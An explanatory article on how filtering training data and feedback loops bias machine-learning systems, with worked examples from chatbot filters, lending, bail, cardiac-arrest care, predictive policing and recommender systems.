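# Feedback loops and bias from training only on filtered or curated interactions

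## What is training on filtered interactions, and when does it bias a system?

Many machine-learning systems learn from records of their own use. A bank fits its credit model to loans it has already made, and a chatbot developer may train the next version on conversations with the current one. Before training, a person or program usually removes some of the records, often for good reason. These may include abusive or garbled records, failed attempts, or answers nobody liked.

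Here, an *interaction* is a recorded exchange between a system and a person or its surroundings, including any logged outcome or rating. A *filter* is any rule, applied automatically or by people, that determines which interactions stay in the training data. Its *pass rate* for a given kind of interaction is the share of that kind it keeps.

Filtering biases a system when some kinds of interaction pass the filter more often than others. If a filter keeps nearly all of one kind and only half of another, the kept data differ systematically from the whole, and the resulting error is called *selection bias*. A single round of training is enough to produce it. A *feedback loop* is a cycle in which a trained system influences the data used to train its next version. Either can exist without the other. Selection bias alone stays the same size from round to round, but a feedback loop can make it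 grow or shrink.

### The cycle, and where the filters sit

A developer deploys a model, and the system logs what people ask, what the model returns and any outcome, such as a repaid loan, a click or a complaint. A filter then removes some of the log entries. The developer retrains the model on the rest, alone or mixed with older data, and deploys the new version, which generates the next batch of logs.

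A system has a feedback loop when its decisions affect an earlier part of the process that produces them. In *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) used terms from dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of how interconnected systems change over time, to identify five such parts: which people turn up, what those people are like, what the system records about them, how their cases turn out, and which cases enter the training set. A single lending decision can affect all five. For example, a refusal may discourage similar people from applying, and a high interest rate makes default more likely. Retraining alone does not create a feedback loop. If the developer adds every new record to the training set whatever the model decided about it, and the decisions affect nothing else upstream, the system is an open loop with memory,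 however often it retrains.

Filters come in three kinds, which differ in what happens to the rejected material. The first is the system's own decision. When a lender turns down an applicant, nobody learns whether that applicant would have repaid, so there is never a record of the outcome. Statisticians use the term *selective labels* when outcomes exist only for the cases an earlier decision let through. The second is a quality or integrity check on a finished record, such as a list of banned words, a classifier that scores text for toxicity, or a rule that drops duplicates and suspected fraud. Anyone who kept a copy of the rejected records can still examine them. The third is people's approval or choice. Users rate an answer, pick one of two, click or don't click, or stop using the service, in which case their later interactions are missing too.

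Real systems combine these filters. A conversation may reach the training set only if the user has not already quit, a classifier did not flag it, and someone gave it a thumbs-up. The pass rate that matters is then the product of the rates at all three steps, but the engineer who maintains the classifier sees only the classifier's rate.

### What a filter does to the data

Economists studied this problem well before machine learning researchers did. *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error* (Heckman, 1977), a working paper whose final version appeared in *Econometrica* in 1979, uses the wages of married women as a main example. Researchers can observe a market wage only for women who work, so a regression on those wages mixes what determines a woman's wage with what determines whether her wage is in the data. Having children, for instance, affects whether a woman works, and can therefore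 appear to lower wages even if it has no effect on them.

Heckman noted that selection may come from the people under study or from the analyst who discards incomplete records, and that both distort the results in the same way. Likewise, the effect on a training set is the same whether users quit or engineers delete records. He also showed that if the unmeasured influences on selection are independent of those on the outcome, selection reduces precision but does not introduce bias. In his own survey data, he found evidence of selection bias in the equations for hours worked but little in those for hourly wages, though both came from the same women.

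Zadrozny (2004), in *Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias*, carried the idea over to classifiers. Write x for the input (a user's question, an applicant's file), y for the outcome, and S=1 for "kept". By the ordinary rules of probability, the mix in the kept data is

p(x, y | S=1) = p(x, y) · P(S=1 | x, y) / P(S=1).

The first factor on the right is the mix of interactions in the full data. The fraction is the pass rate for that kind of interaction divided by the overall pass rate, so filtering raises the share of kinds that pass more often than average and lowers the share of those that pass less often. If every kind passes equally often, the fraction is always 1, and filtering makes the dataset smaller without changing the mix.

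Now suppose the pass rate depends on the input alone, so that P(S=1 | x, y) = P(S=1 | x). Summing the formula over outcomes gives p(x | S=1) = p(x) · P(S=1 | x) / P(S=1). Divide the one by the other and the selection terms cancel:

p(y | x, S=1) = p(y | x).

A filter that drops half of all long conversations at random, regardless of how they ended, makes long conversations rarer but doesn't change the proportion of them that ended well. A model that predicts how a conversation ends from its length can therefore still learn the right answer.

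A model needs some examples of each kind of case to learn from. An interaction's *propensity* is the probability that a system showed, accepted or kept it, and *overlap* is the requirement that every kind of case has some chance of being kept. Where overlap fails, the model has to extrapolate, and the result can't be checked against the kept data. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) point out in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that overlap often fails when human experts make the selection, because they never let through the cases they find easiest to reject.

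Even with overlap, an input-only filter can do harm. Estimates are noisier where the filter leaves less data, and a model too simple to fit every region will fit the crowded ones at the expense of the sparse ones. Zadrozny distinguished "local" learning methods, which given enough data depend only on p(y | x), from "global" ones, which also depend on p(x). She then tested four methods on the public Adult dataset, training on samples in which people under 30 were nine times as likely to appear as older people and testing on the unfiltered population. The gap between biased and unbiased training narrowed as the samples grew for logistic regression, but not for a support vector machine. Naive Bayes, which assumes that the input features are independent given the label, made more errors as the biased sample grew. Decision trees handled the bias well, although her analysis had classed them as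 global.

The good result for logistic regression depends on the model having the right shape. In Zadrozny's illustration on synthetic data, the true relationship was itself a logistic curve, so the model could recover the whole curve from an uneven scatter of points. If logistic regression cannot represent the true relationship, the fit will be weighted towards the regions where the filter left the most data.

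Filters that depend on the outcome bias the data differently, because they change p(y | x). Suppose users are satisfied in half of a chatbot's conversations, and the filter keeps 90% of those conversations and 30% of the rest. Out of 100 conversations, it keeps 45 with satisfied users and 15 with unsatisfied users, so the satisfaction rate in the kept data is 75%. Collecting more data through the same filter does not help, because the estimate converges to 75% instead of the true 50%.

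In this example, the filter multiplies the odds of satisfaction by the same factor, 3 (90/30), for every type of question. A type that actually satisfies 20% of users appears to satisfy 43%, and one that satisfies 80% appears to satisfy 92%. These rates are too high, but the types stay in the same order, and someone who knew the two pass rates could correct the estimates by weighting the kept records.

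When the pass rate depends on the combination of input and outcome, filtering can also change how subjects rank. Say the chatbot satisfies 60% of people who ask about cooking and 50% of people with a billing dispute, and 90% of satisfied conversations pass the filter in both groups. Dissatisfied cooks are polite, so 90% of their conversations pass as well. Dissatisfied billing customers swear, and an abuse filter passes only 30% of their conversations. In the kept data, satisfaction is still 60% for cooking but 75% for billing, so the chatbot appears to handle billing better. The filter was designed to catch swearing, but it also selects for satisfaction in billing conversations because bad answers cause the swearing.

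Whether a filter depends "only on the input" is partly determined by which variables the model receives. Zadrozny advises including in x every variable that drove the selection, even those with no direct bearing on the outcome. If a filter uses a customer's account history, which also predicts the outcome, and the model never receives that history, then selection still depends on the outcome given the inputs the model does receive.

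An uneven sample can bias a model's evaluation even when it doesn't bias what the model learns, because the average score is meant to describe the whole population. Zadrozny showed this effect on averages with records of charity donors, whose average gift was 15.62. She kept people from the lower four income levels with probability 0.3 and people from the upper four with probability 0.9. Over 1,000 random draws, the average gift in the kept sample was consistently too high. She concluded that correcting the evaluation matters more than correcting the training.

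### One dialect, one filter

For example, a chatbot might have 1,000 acceptable conversations, 800 in standard English and 200 in a dialect. The quality filter is slightly less accurate on the dialect, so it passes 95% of the standard conversations and 75% of the dialect ones. After one round of filtering, 760 standard and 150 dialect conversations remain, and the dialect's share has fallen from 20% to 16.5%.

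How much this hurts depends on the model. Suppose speakers of standard English are happiest with replies of 100 words and speakers of the dialect with replies of 60. A model that can tell the two groups apart learns 100 and 60 with or without filtering, though filtering makes its estimate for the dialect somewhat noisier because it has 150 examples instead of 200. A model that can learn only a single length learns the average, which is 92 words in the full data and 93.4 in the kept data, so filtering moves it slightly further from the length dialect speakers prefer.

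Whether the bias grows depends on who uses the chatbot in the next round. If the filter has no effect on later traffic, 20% of new conversations are still in the dialect, and the bias stays constant, with dialect making up 16.5% of the kept data in every round. The bias grows if each round's traffic instead has the same mix as the data last kept, because dialect speakers find the retrained chatbot less useful and leave. Each pass through the same unchanged filter then multiplies the ratio of dialect to standard conversations by 75/95, so the dialect share of the kept data falls to 13.5% in the second round, 11.0% in the third, and 2.3% by the tenth.

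An intermediate case is probably more realistic. If half of each round's traffic follows the mix kept in the previous round and the other half is new traffic with the original 20%, the decline slows and then stops.

| Round | Dialect share of kept data, traffic unaffected | Half the traffic follows the last kept mix | All traffic follows the last kept mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.5% | 16.5% | 16.5% |
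| 2 | 16.5% | 15.0% | 13.5% |
| 3 | 16.5% | 14.3% | 11.0% |
| 10 | 16.5% | 13.9% | 2.3% |

The usual dashboard would not show any of this. In the fully closed loop, the overall pass rate rises from 91.0% in the first round to 91.7% and then 92.3%, because fewer of the conversations the filter handles badly take place each round. *Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems* (2019) similarly observes that as a badly served minority shrinks, it counts for less in the average, so overall accuracy can improve while accuracy for the minority gets worse.

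These pass rates are invented, but gaps in the same direction exist. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) studied African American Language, a rule-governed variety of English that many Black Americans speak, in the web text that developers use to train language models. They ran 16 automated filters on samples of it and of the variety associated with white Americans, and 13 were more likely to remove the African American Language samples. The comparison used average scores, which become pass rates only after a developer chooses a cutoff.

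Their document counts come closer to a pass rate. C4, a large collection of web text, exists in one version filtered with a block list of banned words and one without. An automatic classifier labelled 447,032 documents in the unfiltered version as African American Language and 280,604 in the filtered one, so about 63% got through, compared with about 92% of all documents. The 63% is a rough guide because the classifier's labels are rough. Annotators who speak the dialect natively found identifiable features of it in fewer than half of the labelled documents they checked, and many of the others were lists of search terms and artists' names. The block list also partly worked as intended, since annotators judged a larger share of the unfiltered texts to be inappropriate or stereotyping. Because these are web pages rather than interactions, the counts are evidence of unequal pass rates but not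 of whether anyone's behaviour changes as a result.

### When the loop amplifies, and when it doesn't

The dialect example is weakest at the behavioural step, because it assumes that traffic copies the kept data. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) replaces that assumption with a model of whether users stay. The number of users from a group in the next round equals the number in this round times the fraction who stay, plus the number of newcomers. The fraction who stay falls as the group's average error rises. The developer trains on whoever is present and minimises average error, which favours the larger group. Users therefore filter the data by leaving, without any engineer deleting anything.

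Even a perfectly balanced user base may not stay balanced. In one of their examples, half the users want the answer −1, half want +1, and the model can give only one number. Minimising squared error gives 0, so every user has an error of 1. Suppose that a fraction exp(−error) of each group returns each round and that equal numbers of newcomers join both groups. If chance makes the +1 group 1% smaller than its balanced size and the other group 1% larger, the fitted answer moves to −0.01 and the +1 group's error rises to about 1.02. A few more of its members then leave, and in the next round the shortfall is 1.1%. The shortfall keeps growing, and the only stable states are those in which the model serves a single group. If users were less sensitive to error, or the model were flexible enough to serve both groups, the same small imbalance would disappear.

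Hashimoto and colleagues also simulated a classification task that began with two groups of equal size and similar accuracy. Random fluctuation was enough to make the groups diverge. After 500 rounds, almost no samples came from one group, and accuracy for that group had collapsed.

The study came closest to testing real users in an experiment on text autocompletion. The researchers trained systems on tweets, with the share in African-American English varying from 10% to 90%. They had 1,000 online workers retype tweets in that dialect or in standard American English, then asked the workers whether they would keep using such a system. When the researchers fed the answers into their model, median retention for the minority dialect was 0.7 under ordinary training and 0.85 under a training method designed to protect whichever group fares worst. However, the rounds of leaving and retraining were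 simulated, and the workers typed in an assigned dialect that may not have been their own. The study is therefore better evidence that worse service would drive speakers away than of how quickly they would leave.

Treating groups equally may not stop the drift. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) uses the example of non-native speakers abandoning a speech recogniser. It shows that a fairness rule helps if it equalises whatever makes people stay or leave, but can make the smaller group shrink faster if it equalises something else.

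Feedback loops can also leave the balance of the data unchanged. In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2022) analysed a system whose outputs re-enter its training data as labels. In their example, two-thirds of a set of photographs of women in healthcare are labelled "nurse" and one-third "doctor", and nothing in the pictures distinguishes the two groups. A model that always gives the most likely label will label every new photograph "nurse". If people and the model each label half of the new photographs, the share of nurses in the data drifts from 67% towards 83%. A model that instead picks labels at random in the proportions it learned will label two-thirds of them "nurse", so the share stays at 67% however often the developer retrains it.

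They proved a general limit on how far the bias can shift. Suppose each round adds m examples labelled by people and k labelled by the model, and training never shifts the bias by more than δ from that of the training data. Then the total shift always stays below δ · (m + k)/m. This limit is 2δ when the two numbers are equal, and 10δ when there are nine model-labelled examples for each human-labelled one. Fresh human data limits the shift here, as the half of the traffic that arrives with the original mix does in the dialect example. The proof assumes that the photographs people take never change, only the labels, so it does not cover users who leave.

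Feedback loops can reduce bias as well as increase it. Pagan and colleagues simulated a recommender with 1,000 users in two groups and switched on one type of loop at a time. When users who received no recommendation left, and newcomers tended to resemble those who remained, the second group fell from 504 members to 89 and stayed there. In another run, the system initially underestimated that group's interest in an item by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each round of use gave it a new, accurate measurement, and the underestimate disappeared.

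In another run, an untrained model learned only from the users to whom it had recommended the item. Its errors for the more interested group disappeared quickly. Its errors for the less interested group lasted far longer, and they disappeared only because noise occasionally pushed a member of that group over the recommendation threshold, which gave the system a record it would otherwise never have had.

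## What happens when a system's own decisions determine which outcomes it sees?

Under selective labels, a system sees outcomes only for the cases it accepts, so it gets evidence about its wrongful acceptances but none about its wrongful rejections. For example, a lender's records show which borrowers defaulted, and the next model can learn from those defaults, but they don't show which rejected applicants would have repaid.

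Suppose a lender breaks even on a type of applicant if 80% of them repay. It thinks that 90% of market traders repay, but the true figure is 70%. It lends to them, and after a few hundred loans the defaults have corrected its estimate to about 70%. It also thinks that 70% of seasonal workers repay, when the true figure is 90%. It lends to none of them, so it never sees whether they would repay, and its estimate is still 70% after ten years of retraining.

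Even a lender that plans for this problem can stop learning about applicants. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) derives the best policy for a lender facing a single type of applicant whose repayment rate it does not know. If the lender values money now more than money later, it should start leniently, because early loans also provide information, and become stricter as outcomes accumulate. Eventually it may be best to stop lending, after which the lender sees no new outcomes, so its estimate never changes and it never resumes. Bad luck among the first borrowers can therefore permanently exclude a creditworthy group, even though the lender acted rationally. If the lender instead cares equally about all future applicants, it should always keep some chance of accepting, which is a form of exploration.

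Courts and hospitals have the same problem. A judge learns whether a defendant would return for trial only by releasing the defendant, and a doctor sees test results only for the patients she tests. As De-Arteaga and colleagues point out, a model trained on such records estimates the chance of the outcome only among cases that a person chose to release or test. As with any filter, this doesn't bias the estimate if the person decided using only the recorded features, but judges and doctors see much that nobody records.

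### Bail, and the reasons missing from the file

*The Selective Labels Problem*, a 2017 paper that helped to establish the term, used bail as an example. The best-known attempt to compare a model with human decision-makers under these conditions is also about bail. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) used the records of 758,027 defendants arrested by New York City police between 2008 and 2013. State law required judges to consider only whether a defendant would fail to appear in court, so the researchers used failure to appear as the main outcome. Judges released 73.6% of the defendants, and 15.2% of those released failed to appear. The researchers trained a model on the released defendants, using their current charge, criminal record and age, and then used it to rank all the defendants by risk.

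Part of the comparison relies only on observed outcomes. Judges released 48.5% of the defendants whom the model placed in the riskiest 1%, and 56.3% of those they released failed to appear. Jailing them would have prevented these failures.

It is harder to evaluate the model's decisions to release people whom the judges had jailed, because no one observed what those people would have done if released. Kleinberg and colleagues assigned each jailed defendant the outcomes of released defendants with similar files. On the assumption that the two groups would have behaved alike, releasing people in order of predicted risk would have reduced failures to appear by 24.7% with the same number in jail, or reduced the number jailed by 41.9% with no more failures to appear.

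The assumption fails if judges had good reasons for their decisions that weren't recorded in the file. The researchers' example is a gang tattoo, which a judge can see but the model's data doesn't include. Suppose 100 young defendants have identical files. If released, 10% of the 80 without a tattoo would miss court, as would 60% of the 20 with one. The judges release the 80 and jail the 20, so the records show a 10% risk for anyone with this file. Using that rate to fill in the missing outcomes predicts that releasing the other 20 would add two missed appearances, when it would add 12.

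If a court released those twenty on the model's advice, their missed appearances would enter the records, and training the next model on those records could correct the error. Unrecorded information, such as a person's manner or appearance, can also lead a judge to jail people who are safer than their files suggest. No record will show this as long as they stay in jail.

Kleinberg and colleagues had several reasons to think that hidden information did not explain their result. Most of the estimated gain came from jailing high-risk people whom judges had released, which the researchers could measure directly. They also tested a worst case by assuming that every defendant the most lenient fifth of judges would have jailed would miss court if released. The reductions in failures to appear and in jailing were still 58.3% and 44.2% of the original estimates, respectively. Comparisons between lenient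 and strict judges supported the same conclusion. The researchers also trained a second model to imitate the judges from the files alone, and it did better than the judges, which suggests that judges' departures from their own usual patterns were mostly noise.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, a later study of bail decisions by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, supports this reading. It found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode its recommendation, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random. These results describe judges on average, so a tattoo, or something like it, could still matter a great deal for one kind of defendant.

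### When the decision changes the outcome

Jailing a defendant hides what they would have done if released, but a patient whose life support is withdrawn has a visible outcome, death, even if they would have recovered with continued treatment. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, studied 2,497 patients treated after cardiac arrest. For 1,429 of them, nobody can know whether they would have recovered with continued treatment, because doctors withdrew or limited it or because something else, such as organ failure, intervened. If a developer records all these deaths as failures to recover, the model largely learns when doctors used to stop or limit treatment. Doctors who trust its pessimistic forecasts will then withdraw treatment from similar patients, who will die, and the forecasts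 will look accurate.

Performative prediction is the study of models whose deployment changes the population they predict. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave it a general mathematical form. One of their examples is a bank whose high interest rates make default more likely. Write θ for the model's parameters and D(θ) for the population that results when the bank deploys that model. *Repeated risk minimisation* means deploying the current model θₜ, collecting data from D(θₜ), and choosing as the next model the one with the lowest average loss on those data:

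θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over z drawn from D(θₜ).

Here z is one case and ℓ is the loss, which measures how badly the model did on that case. A stable point is a model that this procedure leaves unchanged.

In one of their examples, a feature x is either 1 or −1, and the model predicts that an event will happen with probability ½ + θx. The true probability is ½ + μx + εθx, where μ is the real effect of the feature and ε is how strongly the prediction influences the outcome. If μ and ε are both 0.2 and θ starts at 0, repeated retraining changes θ to 0.2, 0.24, 0.248 and so on, approaching μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25. At that limit, the model predicts a 75% probability when x = 1, and the event happens in 75% of those cases. Without the model's influence, the rate would have been 70%, but this can't be determined from the latest data.

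A stable point need not be the best model either. In this example, the lowest error comes at μ/(1 − 2ε), or about 0.33. That model's predictions are too extreme: it predicts 83% for cases with x = 1, when the true figure is 77%. It still has a lower average error than the stable point because its extreme predictions push the outcomes further to one side, which makes them easier to predict.

In the general theory, whether retraining converges depends on three quantities. The first, ε, limits how far the population can move for a given change in the model. The second, β, limits how much the slope of the loss can change when the data or the parameters change slightly. The third, γ, is the least curvature the loss can have, so a large γ means that the data determine the best model precisely. Perdomo and colleagues proved that one round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two models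 by at most εβ/γ. If this ratio is below 1, retraining converges to a single stable point wherever it starts. At a ratio of 0.5, for example, each round at least halves the remaining distance to that point.

When the condition fails, repeated retraining can fail to ever settle. In another of their examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts ½ or more and 1 whenever it predicts less, much as a forecast of heavy traffic might empty a road. Each retrained model fits the last round perfectly but is completely wrong about the next, so the predictions alternate between 0 and 1.

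### Retraining on accepted cases alone

The convergence theorem assumes that the developer sees outcomes for a fair sample of everyone in D(θₜ), but a lender sees outcomes only for the people it accepts. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows how much this can matter, using an example in which the population does not react to the model at all.

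Every applicant in the example would repay. Ninety per cent have the feature x = −1, and the other 10% have x = 1. The model has one parameter, θ, which ranges from 0 to an upper limit B. It estimates the probability of repayment as σ(θx), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability. The lender accepts an applicant if θx is at least 0. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual outcome.

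With outcomes for everyone, the average loss is

0.9 · log(1 + e^θ) + 0.1 · log(1 + e^−θ).

Its slope is σ(θ) − 0.1, which is always positive because σ(θ) is at least ½ for every permitted θ. The best choice is therefore the smallest permitted value, θ = 0.

If the lender deploys any θ above 0, it rejects everyone with x = −1. The accepted applicants all have x = 1 and all repay, so when the lender retrains only on them, the average loss is log(1 + e^−θ), which falls as θ rises. Retraining therefore selects the largest value available, θ = B. After one round, the result is as far from the earlier answer as the range allows. The next round changes nothing, because the model at B also accepts only applicants with x = 1, who all repay.

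If B is 5, the final model gives accepted applicants a 99.3% chance of repaying and rejected applicants a 0.7% chance, although all of them would repay. Its average loss over the whole population is about 4.5, compared with 0.69 for θ = 0. Its loss is below 0.01 on the accepted applicants, the only ones the lender can check.

The filter in this example depends only on the input, which is normally the safer case, and the repayment rate in the accepted data is correct. The problem arises because there is no overlap, since no applicant with x = −1 is ever accepted, and because the model has no intercept, a constant term that would let it raise its estimate for everyone at once. Without an intercept, it can raise its estimate for one group only by lowering it for the other. A model with an intercept could learn from full data that everyone repays. If trained only on accepted cases, it would still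 have no evidence about x = −1, and its estimate there would depend on the limits the developer had set for the parameters.

The example is deliberately extreme. It proves that the gap can reach its maximum but doesn't show how large the gap usually is. Even the "correct" answer of θ = 0 is a poor model, because it assigns a 50% chance of repayment to people who are certain to repay. Valdrighi and colleagues use the example to motivate a more cautious retraining method that also uses the rejected applicants' features.

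The problem can be less severe in real data. De-Arteaga and colleagues studied 83,311 referrals to a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call workers decided which referrals to investigate, and the researchers knew whether a child later went into care only for the investigated referrals. A model trained on those referrals gave fairly low risks to the ones that workers were almost sure to dismiss, so it extrapolated in line with the workers' judgement. The researchers then altered the data so that every referral with a 90% or lower chance of investigation counted as dismissed and harmless. This time the model did not extrapolate correctly. The first result is only partly reassuring, since the model and the workers could both have been wrong.

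### Patrols that go where police recorded crime

Police departments decide where to send officers, and a crime that only a patrol would notice goes unrecorded if no patrol is there. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this with an urn. One officer covers two areas, A and B. The urn holds a red ball for each recorded crime in A and a black ball for each recorded crime in B. Every morning the officer draws a ball, puts it back, and patrols the area that matches its colour. If she discovers a crime there, she adds one ball of that colour; otherwise, the urn stays the same. She never adds a ball for the area she didn't visit that day.

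The model idealizes the police by assuming that officers have no prejudices and discover crime at its true rate in whichever area they visit. The aim is only for each area's share of patrols to match its share of crime.

Suppose first that the two areas have equal crime rates. In the long run, the share of patrols going to A settles at a random value drawn from a Beta(r, b) distribution, where r and b are the numbers of red and black balls at the start. With one ball of each colour, the distribution is flat, so A is as likely to end up with about 90% of the patrols as with about 50%. With a long history, the share stays close to where it began. If past policing left 600 records in A and 400 in B, A will keep getting about 60% of the patrols indefinitely, even though its crime rate is the same as B's.

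With unequal rates the result is more dramatic. If there are n_A red and n_B black balls, and λ_A and λ_B are the chances of discovering a crime on a visit to each area, the next new ball is red with probability

n_A λ_A / (n_A λ_A + n_B λ_B).

An area's share of new balls depends on its crime rate, which sets the chance that an officer there discovers a crime, and on its existing record, which determines how often officers are sent there. If the crime rates are 10% in A and 11% in B and both areas start with the same number of balls, B at first receives 52.4% of the new balls, which equals its share of the crime. Once B holds 52.4% of all the balls, it receives 54.8% of the new ones, and its share keeps climbing. Ensign and colleagues proved that in the limit B gets every patrol.

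That limit can take a very long time to reach. With rates of 10% and 11% and a record that never expires, B would typically reach 90% of the patrols only after billions of recorded crimes. The shift is faster when the rates differ more or records expire sooner. In simulations with estimated crime rates from Oakland, California, where each ball had a 1% chance of disappearing every day, patrols drifted towards a single area within 1,000 simulated days. A proportional allocation would have given that area 56.7% of patrols in one comparison and 61.0% in another.

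The researchers correct the feedback loop by discarding some records. When the officer discovers a crime, she draws a second ball and adds the new one only if the second ball has the other colour. If A gets 90% of the patrols, she drops 90% of the crimes she discovers there and only 10% of those she discovers in B. The extra discarding cancels out the extra patrols, so the balls accumulate in proportion to the true crime rates. Keeping every record but giving it less weight the more often police visit the area would have the same effect.

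The correction also worked on a commercial algorithm without changing the algorithm itself. PredPol, a predictive policing company, had published an algorithm adapted from models of earthquake aftershocks, in which each recorded crime temporarily raises the predicted rate nearby. In 300 simulated runs of a year each, the algorithm's patrol shares varied wildly and did not settle in proportion to crime rates. With the discarding rule applied to its input data, the shares still fluctuated, but around the correct level. The rule assumes that officers discover crime at its true rate, and Ensign and colleagues warned that it might fail if they do not.

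### Oakland, and the objection about residents' reports

The Oakland data came from an earlier study, *To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016), which estimated drug crime without police data by combining a synthetic population of the city with a national health survey on drug use. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly across Oakland, but some largely non-white, low-income neighbourhoods had about 200 times more drug arrests than the areas outside them.

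They then ran PredPol's algorithm on the police records for each day of 2011. It would have directed patrols at black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups' estimated rates of drug use were about the same. This disparity comes from selection bias carried over from the old records into the predictions, not from feedback.

To test for feedback, they assumed that officers sent to a location would record 20% more crime there, and fed the extra records back into the algorithm. Compared with a run without the extra records, the predicted crime rate in targeted areas rose further and further above the rate elsewhere. This was a simulation, and The Markup (2021) noted in its own investigation of PredPol that the study did not use predictions the company had actually made for a police force.

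A more serious objection is that working systems rely mostly on crimes that residents report, such as burglary and car theft. A burglary victim calls the police whether or not a patrol is nearby, so these reports don't depend on where officers were sent. The urn model can include such reports. Ensign and colleagues derived a formula for the long-run share when residents report crime at its true rate. If reports and discoveries carry equal weight, the formula gives the following results.

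| Areas compared | Proportional share for the area with more crime | Long-run share, discoveries only | Long-run share, half the weight on reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime rates of 11% and 10% | 52.4% | 100% | 53.6% |
| Oakland area with most records and the runner-up | 56.7% | 100% | 59.9% |
| Oakland area with most records and a random area | 61.0% | 100% | 65.9% |

Residents' reports reduce the runaway loop to an overshoot of one to five percentage points, but this large improvement depends on the reports being accurate. Research reviewed in *Permanent and transitory crime risk in variable-density hot spot analysis* (2025) indicates that people are more willing to report crime when they see the police as legitimate, and that this willingness varies between places and over time. If heavy patrolling changes how residents see the police, it also affects what they report, and the reports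 become part of the loop.

Lum replied similarly in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, a research organisation. She wrote that the Oakland data had included reported crimes as well as arrests, and that any police records will over-represent some places. She also noted that the feedback result would hold even if the estimates of drug use were wrong, because adding extra records from targeted areas makes even a representative dataset unrepresentative.

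The only field experiment among these studies found no significant difference in the proportions of black, Latino and white people among those arrested when police used patrol maps from an algorithm rather than a human analyst. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) analysed a trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department, where officers received one of the two maps, chosen at random each day. Brantingham and Mohler had helped to develop the algorithm, which used reports of burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles. Arrests inside the marked areas roughly doubled on algorithm days, but those areas also had more crime, and arrests per crime were unchanged in two divisions and lower in the third.

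This is good evidence that the algorithm did not make arrests more racially skewed than the analysts' maps did. It doesn't show that either pattern of arrests was fair, as Brantingham and colleagues acknowledged. They also cautioned against extending the result to systems that learn from arrests or from offences that police have more discretion to pursue, as in the Oakland simulation. Because the trial alternated algorithm days and analyst days within the same divisions, it was not suited to detecting a bias that builds up over many rounds of retraining.

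The urn model also leaves out deterrence. If patrols prevent crime, a heavily patrolled area has fewer crimes left to record, which works against the feedback loop. At the average level of patrolling in Los Angeles, crime fell by an estimated 7.4% on algorithm days and 3.5% on analyst days, though the estimates were too imprecise to establish a difference between the two. A more recent simulation, *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026), used crime data from Baltimore and also left out deterrence. It assumed the same reporting rate in every neighbourhood, and its discussion of limitations raises the possibility that a few days of high crime in different neighbourhoods could reverse the direction of the bias.

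## How do recommender systems come to learn from their own choices?

A recommender system picks a few items for each user, such as videos or products, from a catalogue that may hold millions. An item has *exposure* to a user when the system shows it to them, and without exposure there is no click, view or rating to log. Recommenders therefore have the selective-labels problem, because the decision to show an item determines which outcomes are recorded, just as the decision to grant a loan does in lending.

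Missing data is easier to overlook in recommender systems than in lending. A rejected loan application leaves the repayment record blank, but a table of clicks has the same zero for a song the user ignored and one the user never came across. Suppose a platform with 100,000 users shows a new song to 1,000 of them, and 120 click on it. It shows a familiar song to everyone, and 1,000 click. Among users who were shown each song, the click rate is 12% for the new one and 1% for the familiar one. If the developer counts every missing click as dislike, the new song's rate falls to 0.12%, and the familiar song looks about eight times as popular. Propensity weighting, which weights each click in inverse proportion to the item's chance of being shown, can correct this error, but only for items that were shown to some users.

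### How a good item disappears

A system that logs exposure correctly can still stop showing a good item. Suppose users click on item A 10% of the time and item B 12%. The system shows each item 20 times, then always shows the one with the higher click rate so far.

The chance that B gets no clicks in its 20 showings is 0.88²⁰, or about 8%. If A got at least one click, which happens 88% of the time, its recorded rate will stay above zero however few people click on it later. B's rate stays at zero because the system never shows it again. The system permanently drops the better item in this way in about 7% of cases. It can also drop B after one click. B's recorded rate is then 5%, and if A got two or more clicks, A's rate will usually stay above that.

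As with the lender's estimates, later records correct an estimated click rate that is too high, but not one so low that the system stops showing the item. A longer trial would help, since the chance of B getting no clicks in 100 showings is about 3 in a million. But a platform with millions of items can't give each one a long trial with every kind of user.

### What a personalisation filter fails to learn

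A model that predicts from an item's features can make this mistake about a whole region of the catalogue. *Evolution and impact of bias in human and machine learning algorithm interaction* (Sun, Nasraoui and Shafto, 2020) simulated a user who likes half of 2,000 items. Each item is a point on a plane, with the liked items clustered around one centre and the disliked items around another. A naive Bayes classifier started with 100 liked and 100 disliked items. In each of 200 rounds, it picked another item, learned whether the user liked it, and retrained.

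The researchers compared three ways of picking the item, running each 40 times. A personalisation filter favoured items that the classifier predicted the user would like. Active learning chose the item whose predicted label was least certain, and random selection served as the baseline. With active learning and random selection, the number of items classified as relevant settled near the true number. With the filter, that number kept falling and by the end had dropped by about two standard deviations.

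Sun and colleagues also measured what they called the blind spot, the liked items that the classifier predicted the user would probably dislike. The filter enlarged it slightly, from about 7 of the 200 liked items set aside for this check to about 8 (reported as 4%). The increase is statistically clear but would hardly matter to a user.

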